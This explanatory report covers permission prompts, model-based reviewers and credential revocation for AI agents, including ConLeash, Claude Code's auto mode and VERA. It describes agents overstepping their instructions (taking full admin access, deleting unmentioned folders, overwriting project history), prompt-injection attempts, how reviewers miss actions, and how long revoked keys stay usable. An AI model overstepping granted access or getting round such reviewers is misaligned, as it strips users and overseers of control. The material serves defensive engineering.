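Prompts could be more useful if they came less often and each answer covered more of the agent's later calls. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with ConLeash, a program that checks an agent's calls to MCP servers. Users can usually choose to allow a tool once or always. If a user always allows file search so that the agent can find prices in a sales folder, the agent can also search everything else on the computer. ConLeash instead offers choices such as this file, this folder or the whole project, and saves the answer as a limit on later calls.

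It describes each call by four properties:

φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩

Here lᵢ is where the input comes from, lₒ is where the output goes, τ is how sensitive the data is, and E is the set of effects, such as reading or writing. Each property has an order from narrow to wide, and φ ⊑ φ′ means that φ is no wider than φ′ in any of the four. ConLeash then makes one of three decisions:

- It refuses the call if it breaks a rule the user has set, such as never sending files from outside the project to other companies.
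- It allows the call if φ ⊑ φ′ for some boundary φ′ that the user has approved.
- It asks the user in all other cases.

A language model works out the four properties, and a conventional program makes the decision. The program also tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so an agent can't get around a rule by compressing a file before sending it.

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 artificial sequences of tool calls, with 3,538 steps in total, based on 13 real MCP servers. It made the correct decision at 98.2% of the steps and caught 99.4% of the calls that it should have stopped or questioned. However, a language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the scores mostly show that ConLeash follows its rules consistently. It did worst with rules set by users, blocking 86% of the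 sequences that broke one when the agent used a single server and 74% when it used several. Some of these rules needed distinctions that ConLeash can't express, such as whether a person invited to a meeting works for the company.

The paper reports an added delay of 8.2 milliseconds per call, but this covers only the final decision. The language model takes another 4.69 seconds to describe each call, unless the system has prepared the description in advance.

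The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. They found 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, and ConLeash caught 278. An "always allow" setting caught none, and auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a model reviews the agent's actions, caught six. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its own study, but the two tests measured different things. Li and colleagues counted any call outside the user's earlier approval, whether or not it did harm, while auto mode checks for harm. In one session, auto mode let an agent delete a folder in a project the user hadn't mentioned, because it treats work on local files as routine.

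Sixteen people each completed three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary permission prompt. Some tasks included steps that went beyond the request, such as emailing confidential revenue figures to outsiders. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, but ConLeash's lasting permissions were much narrower. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through without asking because an earlier answer covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

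Only three of the 16 participants had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, so the problem did exist in this group. But the sample was small, the researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and a researcher supervised every session. The main results cover the options participants chose and liked, which is weaker evidence than a count of the harmful steps they refused.

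At the shop, ConLeash would probably ask for approval when an agent first filled in `export_to`, because the data would be going somewhere new. The supplier's update alone wouldn't trigger a request. ConLeash can't detect a server copying data on its own. Li and colleagues exclude malicious servers from the threats it is meant to handle.

### Who should decide?

Some security researchers want a person to be responsible for every significant increase in access. Surapani and colleagues argue that each consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. Users may agree. All 16 ConLeash participants sided with ConLeash when they considered a case where it would ask the user about an action that auto mode would approve. One said it was "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences".

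South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. The log would then show a person's approval for every decision, even though that person might not have read any of the requests.

This objection is stronger against approving each action than against approving each change in access, because access changes less often. At the rate Ameur and colleagues found for tool updates, a shop with five outside suppliers would get about four approval requests a month, which one manager could read properly. A company with 500 suppliers would get about 400, and its managers would soon be approving them without reading them properly too.

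Fixed rules can handle that volume. The same request gets the same result every time, and an agent can't argue its way to an exception. South recommends that companies govern agents through central policies, so that employees don't have to approve each tool separately. People would then decide only the cases that the rules classify as high-risk.

Users in a hurry write bad rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed anything that runs in Python, which in practice means almost anything. Having administrators write the rules would help, but they also have to decide in advance what counts as high-risk. The shop might reasonably mark its lookup tool as low-risk because it only reads data, and the export address would then arrive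 under that label.

A model can review each request in context without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or tool outputs, which might contain a prompt injection. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about what was flagged. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

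In an example from Anthropic, a staff member asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked the action because of the mismatch.

In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to only 943. The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may choose differently for risky work. In a separate test, none of an outside company's 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The models resisted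 more than 99.9% of the attacks even without it, so we can learn little about the reviewer from this test.

The reviewer's known mistakes are a particular problem for access decisions because they mostly concern the main question in a fresh review, which is whether an old approval covers a new action. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave the reviewer 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

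A fixed boundary like ConLeash's is better suited to that question because it compares the action with a recorded approval. Li and colleagues point out that the two methods can work together, since the boundary catches actions outside the approval and the model catches dangerous ones inside it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

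If each of the shop's 300 daily tickets leads to three tool calls, nobody can review all 900. Fixed limits should decide most of them, and a model can check the rest. The manager can then review the four or so changes a month that widen access, and should see any that send customer data to a new destination, even if the supplier describes the update as minor.

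## How is an agent's access revoked, and how long does it go on working?

A credential that still works may have to be revoked because a review ended in refusal or because an attack left no time for a review. The issuer can usually cancel the credential in its own records within seconds, but the agent or a thief can go on using it at each service that accepts it until the cancellation reaches that service.

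### What revocation does to each kind of credential

An API key is a fixed secret that an agent sends with each request. The service checks it against a list of valid keys, so revoking a key means removing it from the list. Large services keep copies of the list on many servers, and a revoked key keeps working on each server until that server's copy is updated. API keys often have no expiry date, so one that nobody revokes can work for years.

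Under OAuth, the company has to cancel the refresh token as well as the access token, or the agent can request another access token. The RFC 7009 standard lets the agent's software send either token to the authorization server for cancellation. Servers that follow the standard must support cancelling refresh tokens and should support cancelling access tokens. When the agent's software cancels a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it can.

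At this point only the authorization server has a record of the cancellation. Whether the shop's payment service rejects the token depends on how it checks tokens. It may query the authorization server about each token it receives, using another standard, RFC 7662. The reply states whether the token is active, so a cancelled token fails on its next use. Some services save these replies for a few minutes to reduce traffic, and a cancelled token then works until the saved reply expires.

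Many services check tokens on their own instead. The authorization server signs each token, and the service uses the server's public key to verify the signature, then checks that the token hasn't expired. This is quick and works even when the authorization server is down. But cancelling a token at the authorization server doesn't change the token itself, so the service accepts it until it expires. The authorization server could replace its signing key, but that would cancel every other agent's tokens too. The shop's macaroons have a similar limit, because the customer database checks them on its own. The database would need its own list of cancelled macaroons to reject one early.

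An agent in Amazon's cloud, AWS, usually takes on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and gets temporary keys that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. AWS can't recall the keys of a single session, so an administrator adds a rule to the role to block requests from every session that began before a chosen time. Agents that weren't compromised but use the same role then have to start new sessions, and an attacker who can still take on the role can start one too.

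A certificate ties an agent's identity to a cryptographic key that the agent can prove it holds. The issuer can publish a list of cancelled certificates, but this helps only if services fetch the list often. If certificates are short-lived, the company can instead stop renewing them and let them expire. South suggests SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, as a model for agents. It gives each program a short-lived identity document and replaces it automatically. The issuer has to verify what is running on a machine before issuing the document, so the method suits a company's own machines but doesn't extend easily to an agent that runs at another company.

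The broadest measure is to disable the agent's identity centrally. In Microsoft Entra, an administrator can disable the agent's account, which blocks further sign-ins, according to Microsoft. Tokens the agent already has may therefore keep working after the account is disabled. If an account is compromised, Microsoft also recommends removing all its credentials and replacing any secrets it could read in Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys.

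South would go further and delete the compromised identity. Companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts in many applications at once, and an experimental extension would do the same for agents. One deletion would then remove the agent from every connected application.

Revocation is weakest in applications that aren't connected to the central identity system. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) reports that Orchid Security, which sells tools for managing non-human accounts, found two-thirds of these accounts inside individual applications, where standard identity tools can't reach them. If a developer at the shop created a separate login for the refund agent inside the payment service, that login would still work after the agent was disabled centrally.

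### Telling services that something has happened

Entra's access tokens last an hour by default. Microsoft tried shortening their lifetime, but found that this made its products less reliable and more annoying to use without removing the risk. It then adopted a system in which the token issuer notifies services as soon as it detects a problem.

The Shared Signals Framework, a set of standards from the OpenID Foundation, specifies how organisations send one another such messages. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers messages about access, such as notice that a session has ended or a credential has changed. Microsoft made its own version, continuous access evaluation (CAE), generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

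Suppose an agent reads an employee's email in her name, and an administrator learns that somebody has stolen her tokens:

1. The agent already has an access token from Entra that is valid for several more hours.
2. The administrator revokes all of the employee's refresh tokens. Entra sends this event to Exchange, Microsoft's email service.
3. The agent, or the thief, presents the access token to Exchange. The token hasn't expired, but Exchange also checks for events about this employee and finds one.
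4. Exchange refuses the request and tells the software that it needs a new token, so that it doesn't simply try the old one again.
5. The software goes back to Entra, which reconsiders the case and asks the employee to sign in.

Neither a thief nor a legitimate agent can get past the last step without the employee's login, so an agent working overnight will probably stop until morning.

Entra sends events when an administrator deletes or disables a user's account, the user's password changes, someone turns on multifactor authentication, or Microsoft's monitoring rates the user as high-risk. Services can also report back to Entra, for example when requests start coming from a different network. If a company restricts access to known internet addresses, a participating service can refuse a token as soon as somebody uses it from any other address.

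Agents with their own accounts get less of this protection than people do. For such accounts, Entra's events reach only Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's email, files and calendars, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. They don't cover managed identities, accounts whose credentials Azure manages. The program also has to request the feature when it asks for a token, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026). If the developer doesn't know to do this, the agent's token will work until it expires.

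*Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) discusses an August 2026 post in which Microsoft promoted the feature as "instant revocation". Revocation can be slower than that, since events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, according to Microsoft's general documentation.

Entra can also automatically block software accounts it flags as risky, but the feature doesn't cover other vendors' online services or apps that serve many customers. A company therefore could not have relied on it to stop an app like Drift.

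### Cancelling leaked tokens in bulk

Anyone who finds an exposed GitHub token can report it for revocation through a GitHub interface, even if the token's owner hasn't noticed the leak. The interface already covered personal access tokens, and in March 2026 GitHub extended it to OAuth tokens and to the user and refresh tokens of GitHub Apps (GitHub, 2026).

A person can report tokens to GitHub without logging in. They can send up to 1,000 tokens in a request and make 60 requests an hour, so one person could get 60,000 tokens revoked in an hour. GitHub automatically revokes each valid token, removes any access it gave to an organisation, adds an entry to the owner's security log and emails the owner. GitHub can't restore a revoked token, so the owner has to create a new one.

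A stranger who can submit a token to be cancelled could also have used it, and cancelling it is among the least harmful things they could do with it. A thief could still use the interface to disrupt a company's work, but would lose the token's access by doing so.

The interface doesn't cover every credential that gives access to a GitHub account. It leaves out SSH keys, which many developers use to upload code, and the private key a GitHub App uses to obtain tokens under its own identity. It also wouldn't cover the service credential that the shop's developer pasted into a public repository, because GitHub didn't issue it.

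### Adding up the exposure window

The exposure window has three parts. The team has to detect the compromise and decide to act, and then the slowest service has to enforce the decision:

W = D + A + max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

D is the time from compromise to detection, and A is the time from detection to the decision. Lᵢ, the enforcement lag, is how long service i keeps accepting the credential after the team has acted. If a service checks every token with the issuer and saves no replies, its lag is close to zero. If it accepts signed tokens and receives no events, its lag is the token's remaining life.

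An attacker could take control of the shop's ticket workflow through a tampered library. The workflow's signed access token lasts 60 minutes and is renewed automatically, so the attacker always has a working token until the shop cancels the grant. If staff take 40 minutes to notice and 10 to decide, the attacker could have access for up to 40 + 10 + 60 = 110 minutes, because the workflow may have renewed its token just before they acted.

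Because the permissions are separated, this attacker can read only tickets that arrive while they have access. At 300 tickets a day, spread evenly, one arrives roughly every five minutes.

| Detection and decision | Token life | Longest window | Tickets the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes, then 10 | 60 minutes | 110 minutes | about 23 |
| 40 minutes, then 10 | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | about 11 |
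| 1 minute, then automatic | 60 minutes | 61 minutes | about 13 |
| 1 minute, then automatic | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | about 1 |

Shortening the token's life cuts the window by 55 minutes in both cases, which is half of it when detection is slow and nine-tenths when detection is fast. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens copied data for 12 days before Salesloft's first notice. If detection takes that long, 55 minutes is about 0.3% of the window.

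At Binance, making the decision took up most of the time because staff had no ready procedure for cancelling the attackers' delegations. Shorter token lifetimes would not have made that decision faster.

A thief who copies an access token but cannot renew it can use the longer token for at most 60 minutes and the shorter one for at most 5, even if nobody notices the theft. Short-lived tokens help most in this case, because they limit the damage from thefts that the company never detects.

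A short window also protects much less if permissions are broad. With the shop's old shared credential, an attacker copying 100 customer records a second would have taken 36,000 of the 40,000 in six minutes.

### How long revocation takes in practice

Public measurements of enforcement lag are scarce, and the best ones come from researchers who deleted their own keys and kept trying them.

Agavriloae reports in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* that deleting a key or denying a permission on AWS takes effect after only about four seconds, although AWS displays the change at once. That was long enough for an attacker to use a deleted key to create a new one. AWS has since closed this gap, but other changes to accounts and permissions are still delayed, and an attacker with enough rights may be able to undo a restriction before it applies. Agavriloae therefore advises first blocking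 the account at the organisation level, where the attacker has no control.

Google's older API keys keep working much longer after they are deleted. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon ran ten trials, each time creating a key, deleting it and sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys worked for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16.

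One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. The success rate also varied by location. Over the whole window, the median was 22% for a machine in Google's south-east Asian region and about 49% for machines in the eastern United States and western Europe. A thief whose request fails can keep sending requests until one reaches a server that hasn't received the change.

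Meanwhile the owner sees a message that the key can no longer make requests. The owner can't use Google's console to speed up the deletion or confirm when it is complete. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix" and, as Leon understands it, regards the delay as a known property of the system. But deleted service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, and a newer type of key for Gemini in about a minute, so Google can evidently revoke keys faster. Leon suggests allowing 30 minutes for each deletion to take effect and watching for use of the key during that time. The tests sent requests at a modest rate, and the key might keep working for longer if a thief sent more.

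Microsoft's figures come from its documentation, so they are limits to plan for, not measurements. Services that use continuous access evaluation (CAE) should act on an event in near real time, but it may take up to 15 minutes. Services that wait for tokens to expire take longer. Microsoft says that without CAE, Azure DevOps could take up to an hour to react to a deleted account.

Removing an account from a group or editing an access policy is the slowest way to revoke access, and administrators can easily choose it by mistake. The change can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange. Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy changes, and recommends also revoking the user's sessions if the change is urgent.

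| Action | How long the old access may work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an AWS key or deny it a permission | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae |
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Delete a newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Delete an older Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon, ten trials |
| Disable a user in Entra, at a service that receives events | Up to 15 minutes | Microsoft's documentation |
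| Disable a user in Entra, at a service that waits for expiry | Up to 1 hour by default | Microsoft's documentation |
| Change a group or access policy in Entra | Up to 1 day | Microsoft's documentation |

The window stays open until the slowest service cuts off access, so one old key can undo the benefit of short tokens everywhere else. Suppose the shop's ticket workflow calls Gemini with an older Google key. Even with detection in one minute, automatic action and five-minute tokens elsewhere, the workflow's worst case rises from 6 minutes to about 24. During that time, a thief with the key could read any files the shop had uploaded to Gemini.

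OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That excludes the time taken to detect a problem and decide to halt the job. Stopping the output also doesn't revoke access, so any keys the job was using would keep working until somebody revoked them.

### How fast attackers use a credential

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to look for security weaknesses. It has legitimate uses in testing, but Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used it to search GitHub for the secrets that let applications sign in through OAuth. Jones's *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (2026) adds that the attackers began signing in on 28 October, from a single internet address, using leaked credentials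 that were still valid.

*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent searched GitHub, found a secret, signed in to Entra as the application and began taking data from Key Vault, all within five minutes. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, and it corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, wrote and sponsored the article. According to an FBI alert cited in the article, some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

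The five minutes are counted from when the agent began its search, and the secret may already have been public for months. So the case shows how little time a company has once an attacker starts looking, but not how soon after a leak that happens.

Two other reports describe attackers using stolen credentials within minutes. For *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), CyberDesserts put decoy AWS keys on a server that looked like part of an AI system. Over five days in May 2026, attackers using six different set-ups took keys and tested most of them against AWS in under 90 seconds. Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026) summarises a campaign, uncovered by the security company Huntress, in which attackers broke into 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organisations between July and September. They sometimes used a stolen token within minutes of capturing it.

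An hour-long token clearly lasts too long against attackers like these, and so does a Google key that takes 16 minutes to stop working. Even the shop's best case of six minutes would not have stopped the ARTEX agent from starting to copy data. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Fast revocation can shorten a theft already in progress, but a company that wants to prevent one has to limit permissions in advance or make sure that leaked secrets have stopped working by the time someone finds them.

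Many leaked secrets still work. Truffle Security, another company that looks for leaked secrets, rechecked 10,616 complete AWS key pairs that had appeared in public, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active*. It found that 9,308 (88%) still worked, including hundreds with full administrative access to corporate accounts. The study doesn't show that attackers used these keys. A four-second lag at AWS makes no difference to the keys' owners, because nobody has asked AWS to revoke them.

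### Can companies cut off their agents?

*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey of 214 company leaders, which the survey platform Gather ran for the company NewCore. Two out of three said they couldn't cut off an AI agent in a single step. Most of these companies let an agent use its user's own login, and most have at least three sign-in methods. The same agent may therefore appear under a different identity in each system, and staff have to find and disable each one.

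Companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely to have a one-step way to turn an agent off. The survey can't show that naming owners causes this, since well-organised companies may do both. Most of the leaders were confident that they could list every agent in their company, but six in ten of those confident leaders had found an unapproved or unknown agent in the past year.

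These are leaders' opinions of their own companies, and the survey didn't measure how long revocation took. The number of steps is also an imperfect guide to speed. A company that needs four steps but has practised them could be faster than one with a single button that takes effect after an hour. Still, neither method is likely to cut off an agent quickly if it is missing from the list.

### Short-lived tokens or active revocation?

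A company can let tokens expire quickly, or it can keep them longer and cancel them when something goes wrong. Very short-lived tokens look simpler because the issuer and the services don't need to exchange messages, but every agent has to keep going back to the issuer for new ones.

If a large company has 10,000 agents, each making one request a second, its authorization server handles about three renewals a second with 60-minute tokens. With 5-minute tokens it handles about 33, which is still modest. If services instead check every token they receive with the server, it has to handle 10,000 checks a second. Revoked tokens would then stop working almost at once, but few companies would want to pay for that many checks. The shop makes only about 900 tool calls a day, so checking every token would be trivial.

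Outages of the authorization server are a bigger problem than load, and they do more damage the more often access has to be renewed or checked. If the server goes down for 20 minutes and tokens last 5 minutes, every agent stops within five minutes. With 60-minute tokens and evenly spread renewals, about a third of the agents stop before the server recovers. If services check each token with the server and save no replies, every agent stops immediately.

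Some services, such as a machine in a warehouse with a poor connection, can't reach the issuer. They can still verify a token's signature, but they can't check whether the token is still active and may not receive a revocation event. For these services, a short token lifetime is the only dependable limit on how long a revoked token keeps working.

None of this stops an attacker who can renew access tokens. The Drift thieves could, so five-minute tokens would only have given them a little more work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) describes one defence, an Entra setting that ties tokens to a particular device so that a thief can't use a stolen refresh token to request new access tokens from another machine. The setting doesn't help against an attacker who controls the agent, because their requests come from the right device. In that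 case, the company has to cancel the grant.

Microsoft has moved towards longer-lived tokens with active revocation. Software that supports Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) gets access tokens that last up to 28 hours, which Microsoft argues makes applications more stable without weakening security. Graslie agrees in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a long-lived token the issuer can revoke at any moment is better than a one-hour token it can't revoke. Office 365 for IT Pros expresses more doubt about the benefit of longer lifetimes.

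An expiry time takes effect without anyone acting, so the token stops working even if the monitoring breaks or an administrator is asleep. Someone or something has to trigger a pushed event, which then has to leave the issuer, reach every service and match the right account. If any of those steps fails, a thief with a 28-hour token could go on using it for more than a day. Graslie's argument is sound for a known compromise at a service that reliably receives events, but the one-hour token is safer when nobody notices the theft.

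A company can also use both, relying on events for the compromises it detects and a fairly short expiry for those it misses. The shop could have its payment service check every refund token with the issuer, because refunds are few and mistakes cost money, and use five-minute signed tokens for everything else. It should then revoke a test credential at each service and time how long the credential keeps working. The published figures cover only a few large providers, and the shop's slowest service may well come from a small supplier that has never measured its delay.

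## What can still happen after a credential is revoked?

Once every service has stopped accepting a revoked credential, nobody can use it to make a new request. Requests the agent made earlier may still go ahead, because other programs often carry them out with their own credentials.

Suppose the shop discovers at 14:00 that someone has been forging refund approvals, and revokes the refund agent's token at once. Even if every service rejects the token immediately, the agent may have left several things behind.

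| What remains | Example at the shop | Why it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | Twelve refunds waiting in a queue | A separate program works through the queue, using its own account |
| Scheduled task | A goodwill payment that repeats every month | The payment service's scheduler starts it |
| Derived credential | A narrower token for the customer database | The database may accept it until it expires |
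| Sub-agent | A helper sorting through disputed orders | The helper signs in under its own identity |
| Callback | An instruction to send order details to a web address whenever a refund clears | The payment service sends them without a new request |
| Reservation | £50 set aside until a confirmation arrives | Another program can send the confirmation |
| Accepted operation | A refund due to reach the customer's bank tomorrow | The payment service needs no further permission |

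The delegations that kept draining Binance's wallets after it suspended withdrawals were leftovers of this kind.

### Three signs that prove too little

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a team can wrongly conclude that an agent's work is over. The agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with a service. The team then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's process exit. But a worker on another machine can still pick up the queued message and turn the reservation into a payment.

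The payment may still happen even though all three signs are genuine, because they only describe the agent and the payment no longer depends on it. The confirmation means that some software received the request to cancel, the exit means that one program on one machine has ended, and the revocation means that one credential no longer works.

The team could instead stop everything the agent started and every agent it delegated work to. This is safer, but it can shut down work that somebody else independently authorised, and it can still fail to stop a message already sent to another company's system.

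### What "cancelled" means in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) treats slow tool calls as tasks. The server replies at once with a task ID and does the work in the background, while the agent's software checks on progress. The software can send a cancellation request at any time, but MCP's *Tasks* requires the server only to acknowledge it. The server controls whether and when the work stops. A task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as "completed" if the work finished first.

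Under an earlier version of the rules, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), a server was supposed to try to stop the work and had to mark the task as cancelled before replying. The task had to keep that status even if the work ran to completion, so a task marked "cancelled" could have paid a refund. The current version requires less of servers, but its final status is more informative.

The July 2026 revision of MCP moved tasks into a separate extension and removed the method for listing them, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guides to MCP. A team investigating an incident therefore can't use MCP to list the tasks a compromised agent started on a server. The team needs the task IDs, but the current rules let the agent's software delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it sends a cancellation. The shop should keep the IDs in a log that the agent can't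 erase.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different suppliers share tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes these agents as potentially opaque, and one of its aims is to let them cooperate without access to each other's internals. This is convenient for suppliers, but a customer can't look inside another company's agent to see whether it has stopped.

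Cancellation in A2A is also only an attempt, as Zhu and Wang note. It can fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support being cancelled, according to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for one A2A software library. If the request succeeds, the developer should expect no more updates about the task, according to Google Cloud's *Method* for cancelling an A2A task. But a lack of updates is weak evidence that the work has stopped, since a task that kept running without sending updates would look the same.

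Both protocols are right not to guarantee more, because a server can't guarantee that it will stop a payment it has already passed to a bank. The danger comes from software that shows users the acknowledgement as though the work had ended.

Stopping an agent on the company's own machines can also be unreliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) found that the stop functions of common agent frameworks did not reliably stop actions already under way.

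### Which agents should lose their authority?

Before a team can check that an agent's work has stopped, it has to know which other agents should stop too. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for identifying those agents and a way for other companies to check the result.

Suppose the shop's support manager has delegated ticket replies to the ticket agent, and the finance manager has delegated refunds to the refund agent. Both agents delegate customer searches to the lookup agent. The ticket agent also passes foreign-language tickets to a translation agent at another company. That makes three chains of delegation:

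- support manager → ticket agent → lookup agent
- support manager → ticket agent → translation agent
- finance manager → refund agent → lookup agent

Under VERA's rule, an agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain connects it to a trusted starting point, which here means a manager. Let G be the full set of delegations and reach(G) all the agents that such a chain reaches. If somebody withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose their authority are

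T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G − e)

An agent loses its authority when a withdrawal leaves no chain of delegations that reaches it. If the support manager withdraws her delegation to the ticket agent, the ticket and translation agents lose their authority, but the lookup agent keeps its own because the chain from the finance manager through the refund agent still reaches it.

Simpler methods get this wrong. If the shop disables everything downstream of the ticket agent, it also disables the lookup agent, and refunds stop. If it disables only the downstream agents in its own records, refunds still stop, and it leaves the translation agent enabled.

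When managers withdraw several delegations at once, the shop's software has to remove them all before working out which agents a chain still reaches. Suppose both managers withdraw theirs, and the software works out the effect of each withdrawal separately. The support manager's withdrawal disables the ticket and translation agents, and the finance manager's disables the refund agent. The lookup agent stays enabled because each calculation still counts the other manager's chain, even though both chains are gone.

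Liu and colleagues tested how often this matters on random networks of 80 agents. Combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 cases. The networks were artificial, so the figure is weak evidence about real companies, but a team responding to an attack is quite likely to withdraw several delegations together.

### Checking the result from outside

The translation company may want proof that its agent really has lost its authority, and it has no right to see all of the shop's delegations. VERA therefore has each company sign the delegations its agents make, and also sign a complete list of the delegations each of its agents has accepted. After a withdrawal, the shop sends out a list of disabled agents and a list of surviving ones, with the signed evidence for both. The recipient checks that:

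1. Every surviving agent has a chain of signed delegations back to a trusted starting point, and nobody has withdrawn any link in it.
2. For every disabled agent, each delegation it had accepted has either been withdrawn or comes from another disabled agent.
3. No agent is on both lists, and together they match a signed roster of all the agents that had authority before.

The second check relies on the signed lists of accepted delegations. Without them, the shop could make an agent appear to have lost access by leaving out the delegation that still grants it.

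Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. VERA's checker verified all 500 proofs. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent, while disabling everything downstream would have stopped it. The checker also rejected all 500 withdrawals signed by someone with no right to make them and all 260 proofs that left out a delegation.

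The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software applies the rule and that the signatures work, because the correct answer in each case was whatever the rule gave. The 20 repeats show that the software does this consistently, but they don't add new situations. The errors of the simpler methods are more useful. Over 1,960 withdrawals, disabling everything downstream was right only 35.7% of the time, and stopping at the company's own boundary was right 49.0% of the time.

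The researchers designed these workflows, so the results don't show how common shared agents are in practice. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 public applications. In 31 of the graphs, at least one component had more than one parent, so sharing is probably common. But 29 of the 47 graphs contained loops, and VERA's rule doesn't apply to a loop until someone unrolls it into a series of separate runs.

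The rule also assumes that either chain is enough on its own. If the shop required both managers to approve the lookup agent, withdrawing one approval should disable it, so the shop would need a different formula. VERA also determines who should lose authority but doesn't send out that result, so the lookup agent's tools and the translation company would still accept the old authority until they received the update.

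### Is it wise to spare a shared agent?

VERA's rule depends only on who has delegated what. If the support manager withdraws her delegation because the shop is replacing its ticket software, the lookup agent should keep running, since nothing is wrong with it.

The case for leaving the lookup agent's access in place is much weaker after an attack. The agent may have taken requests from a ticket agent that was following an attacker's instructions. If it stored any of that text, such as a note saying that customer records should always go to a certain address, it could act on the note the next time the refund agent calls it. Every delegation behind that call would be valid, so VERA's checker would not detect a problem.

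Liu and colleagues say that withdrawing one delegation and disabling a whole agent solve different problems, and that disabling the agent suits cases such as a stolen key. The same reasoning applies to an agent that may have absorbed hostile content. The team should base its decision on what the agent has been exposed to, and only then check whether it still has authority.

If the lookup agent starts each search in a fresh process and stores nothing, the hostile text is gone when the search ends. The shop can then reasonably leave the agent on once it has ruled out tampering with the agent's code. If the agent keeps notes or saved answers, the shop should suspend it, although this will delay refunds. A shop that ran separate copies for tickets and refunds could avoid that delay by suspending only the copy that the ticket agent had used.

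### Showing that a retired authority can do nothing more

VERA identifies the agents that should stop but doesn't deal with the jobs they have already sent out. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a procedure for those jobs. Its goal is root-scoped quiescence, their term for a state in which a particular source of authority can no longer cause any new action at the covered services, while other work can continue.

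Suppose the shop wants to shut off all authority that comes from the finance manager's refund grant.

1. **Retire the authority.** Each grant has a version number. A central ledger marks the current version as retired, and the finance manager has to make a new grant before anyone can issue refunds again. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and of messages already on their way between them.
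2. **Stop new issuance.** From that moment, nobody can create, pass on or widen any authority under the retired version. Jobs that already have it can still use it at services that haven't yet learned of the change.
3. **Install a barrier at each service.** Once its barrier is in place, a service refuses every action that relies on the retired version. It also issues a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the barrier.
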